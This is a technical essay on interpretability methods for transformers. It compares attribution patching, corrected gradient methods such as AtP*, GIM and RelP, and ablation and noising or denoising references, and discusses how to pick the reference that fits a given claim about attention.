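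Attribution patching fails if the output measure is the KL divergence from the model's original output, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. That divergence is at its minimum in the unaltered run, so every derivative there is zero.

### A decisive weight with a tiny gradient

Attention weights come from a softmax, which flattens out when one token dominates. The derivative of a weight $\alpha$ with respect to its own score (the number that enters the softmax) is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is 0.25 at $\alpha = 0.5$ but only 0.0099 at $\alpha = 0.99$.

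Suppose an attention head splits its weight between two tokens, and the output equals the weight on the first, which is 0.99. A patch to the first token's key lowers its score by 9.19, which reduces the weight to 0.01. The true effect is −0.98, but the first-order estimate is $-9.19 \times 0.0099 = -0.09$, which makes the key look almost irrelevant. Averaging the gradient at the midpoints of five equal steps between the original and patched scores, then multiplying by −9.19, gives −0.98, because some of those points lie where the softmax is steep.

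Because of the same flatness, gradients miss weights that could become important. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, or 4.6 for a weight of 0.01.

The gradient with respect to the weight itself avoids this problem. Let $g_j$ be the derivative of the output with respect to the weight $\alpha_j$, and $\bar g$ the average of these derivatives, weighted by attention. The derivative with respect to the score $e_j$ is then

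$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial e_j} = \alpha_j\,(g_j-\bar g)$$

If the rest of the model responds linearly, zeroing the weight after the softmax changes the output by $-\alpha_j g_j$. Blocking the link before the softmax changes it by

$$-\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}(g_j-\bar g) = -\frac{1}{1-\alpha_j}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial e_j}$$

The effect of blocking a link is therefore 100 times as large as the score gradient at a weight of 0.99, and nearly equal to it at 0.01. Ranking by score gradients places the links with the largest weights in the map too low. Dividing by $1-\alpha_j$ corrects this with almost no extra computation, but the result then estimates the effect of blocking, which includes the growth of the other weights.

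AtP\*, the improved method of Kramár and colleagues, fixes the problem for patched queries and keys in a similar way. It recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. In the two-token example, this gives the correct value, −0.98. The extra step takes less compute than two forward passes for all queries and keys together. In a test of Pythia-12B on naming a city's country, it recovered most of the important attention components that plain attribution patching had ranked too low.

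### Effects that cancel

AtP\* also addresses a second kind of miss, which can occur when an activation raises the output directly but lowers it through a later layer. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the magnitude of the indirect effect by about 4%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a fifth of its true size.

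To reduce cancellation between direct and indirect effects, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's contribution, and average the absolute values of the estimates. The direct effect becomes visible when one of these passes removes the indirect route. The method takes as many extra backward passes as the model has layers. It helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt.

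Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and measured how much computation each method needed to find the activations with the largest patching effects. Plain attribution patching beat alternatives such as patching random groups of activations, and AtP\* usually did better than plain attribution patching. The test measured only how well the methods ranked activations, not how accurately they estimated the size of each effect, and it used few prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend running actual patching on the top candidates. This removes false positives but cannot recover activations that the gradient missed. To check for those, they patch random subsets of the remaining activations and calculate an upper limit on the largest effect still undetected.

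### Tokens that can replace one another

Even a perfect gradient describes only one small change at a time. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows how the softmax can hide the joint effect of two tokens. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Blocking the first token moves its weight to the second, and the output is still 1. Blocking only the second also has no effect, but blocking both reduces the output to 0. The score gradients of the first two tokens are exactly zero, since $g_j = \bar g$.

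This is another form of self-repair, but it happens inside a single head, without a backup head in a later layer. Edin and colleagues found it in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on thresholds they chose, and they searched for positions whose contributions were nearly equal, where the formula already predicts self-repair. They did confirm by measurement that, in these cases, blocking the two largest scores together had a consistently larger effect than the sum of the effects of blocking each one separately.

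Their correction, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and changes backpropagation in three places:

- **Softmax:** It computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more even. With weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 and the same values as before, a temperature of 2 changes the weights to 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The expression $\alpha_j(g_j-\bar g)$ for the first token rises from 0.005 to 0.031.
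- **Normalisation:** It treats the factor by which each normalisation step rescales a vector as a constant. The gradient then ignores the rescaling that would make up for part of a removed component.
- **Multiplication:** It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is $4x$ and a key is $5x$, their product at $x=3$ is 180, but gradient times input gives 360.

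Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The six datasets covered question answering, fact checking, film reviews, tweets and hate speech. The table averages the published scores over the five LLaMA and Qwen models, because AttnLRP was not available for Gemma. DeepLIFT and AttnLRP both pass the output's score backwards by fixed rules.

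| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| GIM | 0.69 | 0.36 |

GIM and AttnLRP are far ahead of the older methods and close to each other. GIM's comprehensiveness was better than AttnLRP's in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset and worse in 9. Integrated Gradients lost its usual advantage over the plain gradient partly because it failed on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where its comprehensiveness was 0.03 or less on five datasets.

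Edin and colleagues also removed each modification in turn. Averaged over five models and all six datasets, the results were:

| Version of GIM | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax change | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the constant normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without the halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Of GIM's three changes, the softmax change motivated the method but contributes least to its success on these tests, so the scores are weak evidence that attention self-repair is the main weakness of gradients. The softmax change does make a large difference in a few cases, such as hate speech on Qwen2.5-3B, where sufficiency worsens from 0.51 to 0.91 without it.

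GIM also did well at finding circuits, the sets of connections responsible for a task. On a public benchmark with four models, it averaged 2.13 on a measure of how well the chosen connections preserve performance, compared with 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching and 1.56 for a version with Integrated Gradients. On a second measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, it only roughly matched the Integrated Gradients version.

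### Agreement with true patching

The direct way to check attribution patching is to patch the same activations and compare the results. Syed and colleagues did this for the connections in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large. Yet across three tasks, attribution patching was better overall than a slower method based on exact patching at recovering circuits that researchers had already identified. Finding the right connections evidently requires much less accuracy than measuring their effects.

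*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) extended the comparison to 14 combinations of model and task. Its error measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of all true effects. This error ran from 7.4% to 68.7%. Kendall's correlation between estimated and true effects ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, so, ignoring ties, the two rankings disagreed on between a third and a seventh of the pairs of components. The correlation was highest for Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts, where the error was still 51.7%, so the estimates can rank components fairly well but get the sizes of their effects badly wrong.

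They reduce the error by adding the second-order term, which measures how the gradient itself changes along the patch. When the patch is large, they divide it into several steps. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
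| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

A single step can make the estimate worse, as in Pythia-410M, and even five steps hardly help on the factual prompts. In those prompts, Zhang and Wang replaced a word with a random one, which may change the activations too much for any estimate based on local derivatives to be accurate.

They trace most of the error to how later layers respond, and find that the curvature at the patched component itself predicts almost none of it. This doesn't contradict the saturation problem, because they patched whole heads and neurons, not individual queries and keys. A head's own softmax is computed before the head's output, so a change to that output doesn't pass through it.

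GIM was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks used to compare them. This is partly because patching one head measures its individual effect, while GIM is meant to approximate the effect of changing several interacting scores together. If two tokens supply the same fact, a score of zero for each can correctly describe their individual effects but miss their joint effect. Edin and colleagues accept that the choice between these measures depends on the causal question, and that GIM is based on the assumption that all the interacting scores change.

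Results on one family of models may not carry over to another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between attribution patching and true patching (Pearson 0.089, Spearman 0.097) in π0.5, the robot-control model whose start token Zheng and colleagues studied. Attribution patching estimated a larger positive effect for changes to direction words than for any other kind of change, but the true effect was negative.

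Changing the backward pass can also make agreement with patching much closer. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output's score among the activations of each layer in turn. This raised the Pearson correlation with true patching from 0.006 to 0.956 for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large on 100 name-choosing prompts. The method did better than attribution patching in all eight models tested, though the comparison covered only one task.

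A few exact measurements can reveal and reduce the error in gradient estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors on a single prompt often share a sign. They patched a sample of neurons, took the median error and added it to the estimates for the neurons they had not patched. With 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample had to include neurons with small estimates, because a median taken only from those with the largest estimates usually increased the error. Anyone who uses gradients as a reference for an attention map could draw a similar sample of links, block or zero them, and report how well the gradients predicted the results.

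### Maps that already contain gradients

Many corrected maps multiply each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight. If $\partial y/\partial o_i$ is the gradient with respect to the head's output at query $i$, the score is

$$\alpha_{ij}\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i}\cdot\tilde v_j$$

The score resembles the contribution weight of Cunningham and Muça Cirone, but it measures the token's vector along the direction that changes the answer instead of along the head's own output. In principle this is an improvement, because a head can produce a large output that doesn't affect the answer.

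Relevance propagation follows the score back through the layers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced an influential version for transformers in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020). *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reports that this version splits relevance locally by a rule derived from a Taylor expansion and carries it through both attention and the residual connections, and that it outperformed maps based on attention alone in image and text classification.

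Some propagation methods, including RelP, hold the attention weights constant. A token then gets credit for what it supplies but not for changing where the head attends. Edin and colleagues object that this may discard crucial information. It may often matter little, since *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of patching a whole hidden state. AttnLRP (2024) instead passes relevance through the softmax, and it divides relevance equally at multiplications, much as GIM does.

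Agreement with gradients says little about any of these maps. Take a single attention layer with fixed weights and no residual connection. Token $j$ can reach the output only through its value vector, so

$$x_j\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i}\cdot\tilde v_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\frac{\partial y}{\partial\alpha_{ij}}$$

In a shallow network, the attention-times-gradient map summed over queries equals the gradient-times-input reference, so the two correlate perfectly whatever the model does. In a deep network they no longer match exactly, but they still use the same backward pass and therefore share many of its errors.

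For example, suppose the output is $\min(1,u)+v$, where token a supplies $u=3$ and token b supplies $v=0.2$. The first term is capped at 1, so its gradient is zero. Gradient times input and the attention-times-gradient map both score a at 0 and b at 0.2. But removing a lowers the output by 1, while removing b lowers it by only 0.2. The map therefore agrees with its gradient reference even though both rank the tokens in the wrong order. The same objection applies less strongly to GlobEnc and other layer-traced maps that researchers validated with gradients, because those maps do not contain the gradient.

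Perturbation tests are more informative, and they generally favour these maps. AttnLRP did far better than averaged attention in Kang and colleagues' experiments on image regions. Schinagl and colleagues' results were less consistent, because the ranking of maps built from attention and gradients changed with the model and the order of removal.

The choice of perturbation can also favour these maps. Zeroing an attention weight after the softmax changes the output by $-\alpha_{ij}\,\partial y/\partial\alpha_{ij}$ to first order, which is the map's formula with the sign reversed. A more independent test, such as replacing words with others that fit the context, should include gradient times input as a baseline, because if a map performs no better than that, using the attention weights has not improved it.

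## What follows when the reference signals disagree?

Ablation, patching and gradients often give the same token different scores. Sometimes a score is wrong, for example because a deletion has damaged the input. But the scores can also differ when every measurement is exact, because each method tests a different claim about the model. The experimenter then has to decide which claim the map is supposed to support.

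### Two functions without measurement error

Suppose a model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. In the first version of the model, either input is enough, as when a text states the same fact twice, and the output is $y=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$. In the second version, the model needs both inputs, as when one sentence names a person's employer and another gives the employer's address, and the output is $y=x_1x_2$. Both versions output 1 when neither input is removed.

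| Measurement for one input | Claim it tests | Redundant evidence | Joint evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when it is missing | The model needs it | 0 | 1 |
| Output when only it is present | It is enough on its own | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | A small change to it would matter | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | It has a share in the total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient in the redundant version is zero because the sum is 2, above the cap of 1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from 0 to the real input. In the redundant version, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. In the joint version, it rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the average is 0.5 in both versions.

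All of these numbers are correct. The removal effect and the gradient agree in both versions, but in the redundant version both are zero for two inputs that together produce the whole output. Integrated Gradients gives both inputs credit but cannot distinguish redundant from joint evidence.

A map's score also depends on the reference. Suppose the redundant function has a third input that it ignores, and a map gives the three inputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The map perfectly matches the ranking by the output each input produces alone (1, 1, 0), but its correlation with the removal effects (0, 0, 0) is undefined because those effects don't vary.

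Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general formula for the gap between the first two rows. Noising corresponds to the first row and denoising to the second, and the two effects differ by an interaction term:

$$\text{noising} = \text{denoising} + I, \qquad I = y(1,1)-y(1,0)-y(0,1)+y(0,0)$$

The interaction is −1 for redundant evidence and +1 for joint evidence. Both kinds occur in GPT-2 small when it chooses between two names. Backup heads that can copy the right name have small noising effects because their interaction is negative. Heads that detect the repeated name have denoising effects near zero because they matter only while other heads are active. An experimenter who used only noising or only denoising would miss one group of heads.

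Patching and ablation can disagree even in a model whose components don't interact. Khemais (2026) proves in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that in an additive model, patching a component changes the output by the difference between its values on the two inputs, whereas ablating it changes the output by its value on one of them. Neither effect limits the size of the other. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the sum of two components is positive. Each component is 2 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, so the sums are 4 and −2. Copying one component from A into B gives 1 and flips the answer. Zeroing one component gives 2 on A and −1 on B, so neither answer changes. The companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), compared the two methods on a circuit in a pretrained model. The effects differed by 0.224 to 0.852 on the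 five prompt pairs tested, on a scale where 1 means patching fully restored the answer.

### Measured disagreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a classifier of news texts, most pairs of methods matched on fewer than 10% of their top 11 words, counting a match only when both methods gave a word the same rank. This measure is strict, since two random rankings of a typical 44-word text would match in only about 2% of places, but the methods also differed by more lenient measures. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either resolved such conflicts by arbitrary rules, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

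On a dataset about criminal defendants, the plain gradient agreed with a smoothed gradient, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the plain gradient disagreed with Integrated Gradients. We would expect this if the two pairs test different claims, as the gradient and gradient times input do even in a linear model.

More recent studies compare reference signals on the components of transformers. The first five rows of the table come from Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the sixth from *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) and the last from *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*

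| References compared | Model and task | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Noising, denoising | GPT-2 small, singular or plural verb | 0.996 |
| Noising, denoising | GPT-2 small, choosing a name, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Noising, denoising | GPT-2 small, choosing a name, new names | 0.509 |
| Noising, denoising | GPT-2 medium, choosing a name, new names | 0.15 |
| Noising, denoising | GPT-2 XL, completing a range of years | 0.10 |
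| Attribution patching, true patching | Llama-3.1-70B, pattern task | 0.60 |
| Attribution patching, true patching | GR00T N1.7, robot control | 0.972 |

Noising and denoising agree best when the two prompts are nearly identical. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far changing the prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later layers curve. Using closer prompts therefore reduces the disagreement, but it also narrows the claim that patching can support, since patching tests only what differs between the prompts.

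The low rank correlation in the Llama result is less alarming than it looks, because the effect sizes had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 and the two lists of the 20 most important heads overlapped by 95%. The low rank correlation must come mostly from the many heads with small effects. An experimenter should check whether two references disagree about the tokens or heads that matter before looking for a deeper reason.

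Attribution patching tracked true patching closely in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, so an experimenter has to repeat the comparison for each model.

Some disagreements arise because a component can act directly or through later components. *reward-lens* (2026) examines reward models, which score language models' answers. For six pairs of answers, it compares each component's direct contribution to the score with the effect of patching that component. The rank correlation between the two was negative for three pairs and at most 0.3 for the other three. In one model, late feed-forward networks had the largest direct contributions, while early components had the largest patching effects. Both results can be right, because an early component acts mainly through later ones. Six pairs are too few to show how common this pattern is.

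*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares attention maps with ablation and patching in a transformer for tabular data. Among the heads numbered 2 in each layer, ablation had its largest effect in layer 0 and patching in layer 6. Head 0 in layer 0 had attention as concentrated as head 2's in the same layer, but ablating it had no comparable effect, so the sharpness of the map did not indicate which of the two heads would have the larger ablation effect.

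Even a single kind of reference, such as ablation, can give very different results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* tests a circuit in GPT-2 that earlier researchers had found for choosing a name. In their test, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when they ablated everything outside it. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating every token position instead of selected ones. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave higher scores, with a median well above 100% in one version.

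Even the order of averaging mattered. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 2/2.5, or 80%, while averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. Anyone who normalises ablation effects before comparing them with an attention map faces the same choice.

### Redundant retrieval of facts

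The function with redundant evidence has a close counterpart in real models. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that a model needs to complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They let only some layers process the vector at the name's position, and in the layers in between they inserted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the layers in between.

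Their search starts at the bottom of the model and skips as many layers as possible at each step. The result is a path, a list of layers that is enough for the answer and from which no layer can be dropped. They ran two versions of the search on 2,000 prompts per model. The first had to end by the earliest layer after which the name's vector needs no further processing, and the second could continue to the top of the model.

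| | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average last layer, first / second path | 4.61 / 13.93 | 7.97 / 18.06 |
| Average length, first / second path | 5.91 / 9.47 | 7.97 / 10.47 |
| Prompts where the second path differs from the first | 80.1% | 82.7% |

Each layer on a path is necessary only while the experimenter is disrupting the layers outside the path, just as $x_1$ becomes essential in the redundant function once $x_2$ is gone. In the intact model, disrupting one path may have little effect because another can supply the fact. But the percentages do not measure how often there is a completely independent backup, because two different paths can share layers. In about a third of the prompts, Hochman and colleagues could also join the beginning of the first path to the end of the second and still get the right answer.

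Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether the model uses the second path in a normal run, and suggest that the path could be a remnant of training. Its position also depends on the method. When they filled the skipped layers with the path's own latest vector instead of the activations for Bill Gates, the second path in LLaMA ended at layer 17.73 on average rather than 13.93, although its length hardly changed.

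These experiments concern layers, but the same problem applies to attention weights. Suppose a map shows the last word attending to "Merkel" in layers 5 to 10. Blocking those links may have no effect even if the model used them, because self-repair can hide the loss. Restoring them in a corrupted run may be enough to recover the answer, but this doesn't show that the model used them in the original run, since they may be an idle backup. Measuring each link's contribution in the unmodified run helps identify such backups, which contribute almost nothing until something else fails.

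*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) found a similar problem with heads selected by their attention. Induction heads help a model continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence. Mean-ablating the five heads that showed this pattern most strongly removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit models got from repetition, depending on the model. In GPT-2-large, where the figure was 3.6%, these heads would seem hardly to matter if judged by ablation alone.

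Removing components together can reveal such redundancy. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much a component's ablation effect grows after the main components are removed. Once $x_1$ is missing, the effect of removing $x_2$ grows from 0 to 1 in the redundant function and shrinks from 1 to 0 in the joint function. Testing all pairs of tokens takes a lot of compute, but an experimenter can restrict the test to sentences that state the same fact or to heads with similar maps.

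### Which claim each correction makes

The right reference for a map depends on what someone would use the map to claim. By definition, a head's raw weights show where it attends, so there is a claim to test only when someone adds that the model needs that attention link. The corrected maps lead to other claims.

| Map | Claim to test | Matching reference |
|---|---|---|
| Raw map of one head | The model needs the links with large weights | Attention blocking, checked against zeroing the weights |
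| Sinks dropped | These tokens distinguish this input from others | Mean or resample ablation, or patching |
| Value weighting | These tokens add most to the head's output | Removing or replacing single contributions inside the head |
| Rollout and other tracing | The final vector depends on these input words | Replacing words in the input |
| Heads weighted by ablation | The heads that the model needs read these tokens | Removing tokens, not heads |
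| Head weights learned from token removal | The scores predict what happens when sets of tokens are missing | Random removals of a new kind |
| Attention times gradient | Small changes to these weights would change the answer | Small measured changes |
| Attention times patching effect | These tokens explain the difference between two prompts | Patching single contributions between those prompts |
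| Edited keys or added registers | The edited model uses these tokens | Removals in the edited model, and in the original if the map is meant to explain it |

Two maps of the same head can therefore both be right. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), some heads put more attention on formatting tokens than on the content of the examples in a prompt, but most of what they added to the answer came from the content. A raw map that ranks the formatting first shows where these heads attend, while a value-weighted map that ranks the content first shows what they contribute.

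The right reference depends on what someone uses a map to claim, not on how the map was computed. People often want to claim more than the reference that matches the map's formula can support. For example, the formula for an attention-times-gradient map describes only small changes, so someone who uses the map to claim that a word was necessary for the model's output has to test that claim by removing the word.

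### Choosing, agreeing, averaging or reporting a profile

When the claim is specific, the best response is to choose the reference that fits it. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) does this in its search for the heads that settle a conflict between contradictory examples in a prompt. It measures each head's direct contribution to the output instead of using patching, because patching a clean activation into a head that merely registers the conflict removes the conflict itself, so that head would wrongly appear to settle it. This reason follows from the claim and would have been just as good before there were any results. The risk is that someone tries several references and afterwards finds a reason to prefer the most favourable one.

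Requiring several references to agree is stricter, but it can reject a correct map. In the redundant function, no map can agree with both the removal effects and the outputs for single inputs. Agreement is also weak evidence when the references share a flaw, as the removal effect and the gradient do in that function. Networks can even be trained to make explanation methods agree more closely, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* does, so the amount of disagreement is adjustable. Requiring agreement makes sense when the claim has several parts, for example that a sentence is both necessary and sufficient for the answer.

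Averaging the references hides the information needed to explain the disagreement. In both functions, the average of an input's removal effect and the output with only that input present is 0.5. With only two inputs, this average is the Shapley value, an input's mean contribution over all orders of adding the inputs. It no longer has that meaning with more inputs or with the gradient included. A gradient is a change per unit of input, so its weight in the average would depend on the units.

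Averages over different tests also depend on how much weight each test gets. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 copies of the letters B and C in varying proportions. They then looked for small sets of heads that carried the effect of the proportions on the model's preference between two answer words. Ablation measured how much of the effect disappeared, and patching how well the heads reproduced it. With all the Cs before the Bs, two ways of selecting 12 heads gave these results:

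| Heads selected by | Removal | Recovery | Equal weights | 75% removal, 25% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal and recovery | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| Removal only | 0.704 | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.690 |

The winner depends on how the two scores are weighted, and nothing about the model determines the right weights. Li and colleagues use equal weights in their search but report the two scores and each direction of patching separately, because an average can hide a weak result in one direction.

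Such a profile can show why the references disagree. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the connections in a circuit by whether noising, denoising or both find them. Connections that only noising finds belong to groups in which the model needs every member. Those that only denoising finds belong to groups in which any member is enough, and those that both find have independent effects that add up. The two methods need comparable thresholds, because a stricter threshold for one puts independent connections in the wrong class.

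A profile can also keep researchers from claiming too much. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied five heads that Qwen2.5-7B needs for adding and subtracting times of day. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, and restoring the leading head's activation in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. To test whether this activation determines which operation the model performs, Quirke moved it from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from a control prompt that also asked for subtraction. The ablation and restoration results show that the head matters, but the transfer test gives no evidence that its activation carries the operation.

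The disadvantage of a profile is that it gives the experimenter more results to choose from. An experimenter can limit this by naming one main reference in advance, based on the claim, and reporting the others to show how far the result extends. For example, if value weighting improves agreement with mean ablation but not with denoising, the first result still supports a claim about what the model's output depends on in this input.

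### Testing the references on known answers

Matching a reference to a claim is not enough if the reference itself is faulty. Planted evidence can test this. The experimenter inserts an invented password into a long text and asks for it, so that the model has no other source for the answer. Three versions of the text should give different patterns:

- **One copy:** Removing the sentence should destroy the answer, and the sentence alone should be enough.
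- **Two copies:** Removing either should have little effect, removing both should destroy the answer, and either alone should be enough.
- **Half the password in each of two sentences:** Removing either should destroy the answer, and neither alone should be enough.

An irrelevant sentence of the same length should have no effect in any version. If deleting it lowers the probability of the password, the deletion is damaging the model, and the same method is likely to exaggerate effects on ordinary texts. The two-copy version is limited because the model may read just one copy and use the other only when the first is missing.

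An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that results from artificial prompts can carry over to ordinary language. They selected eight heads using only prompts made of letters, then ablated those heads while the model identified which of two states was supported by more reports. Average accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. But controlling the prompt does not reveal the model's algorithm, so they had no list of correct heads to check their selection against.

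A model with a known algorithm provides such a list. Tracr translates a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examines a Tracr model that computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One attention head depends on the position of each token. Zero ablation of the connection that supplies the positions breaks the model. Resample ablation has no effect because the positions are the same in every input.

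Earlier researchers had tested three automatic methods on this model and found that none fully recovered the correct circuit. The methods used resample ablation, but the list of correct connections was based on zero ablation. All three methods scored perfectly against a list based on resample ablation. So even with complete knowledge of the program, which connections should count depended on whether supplying the positions was part of the task. Similarly, the rank of an attention sink depends on whether a constant contribution should count.

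Compiled models may also make the references look better than they are. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr programs and found practically no interactions in 99 of them, so noising and denoising give the same scores in those programs. A harder test would use the other 30, or a program written to compute the same quantity in two heads.

Small trained models are more realistic. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), the model has to match each closing bracket with the last unmatched opening bracket, so the token it needs is known. Blocking attention to that token in layer 1 made accuracy collapse. Patching restored nothing before layer 1's attention and everything after it, so the two references agree with each other and with the task. Nesting depth and distance can both be read from the hidden vectors, but removing the directions that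 encode them did not make accuracy collapse.

However, we can know a model's task without knowing which algorithm it learned. Quirke trained the same small transformer three times on addition and subtraction, and only one of the three developed a compact internal state that could switch the operation when moved to another prompt. Before using a trained model to check reference signals, researchers therefore have to establish how that particular copy works.
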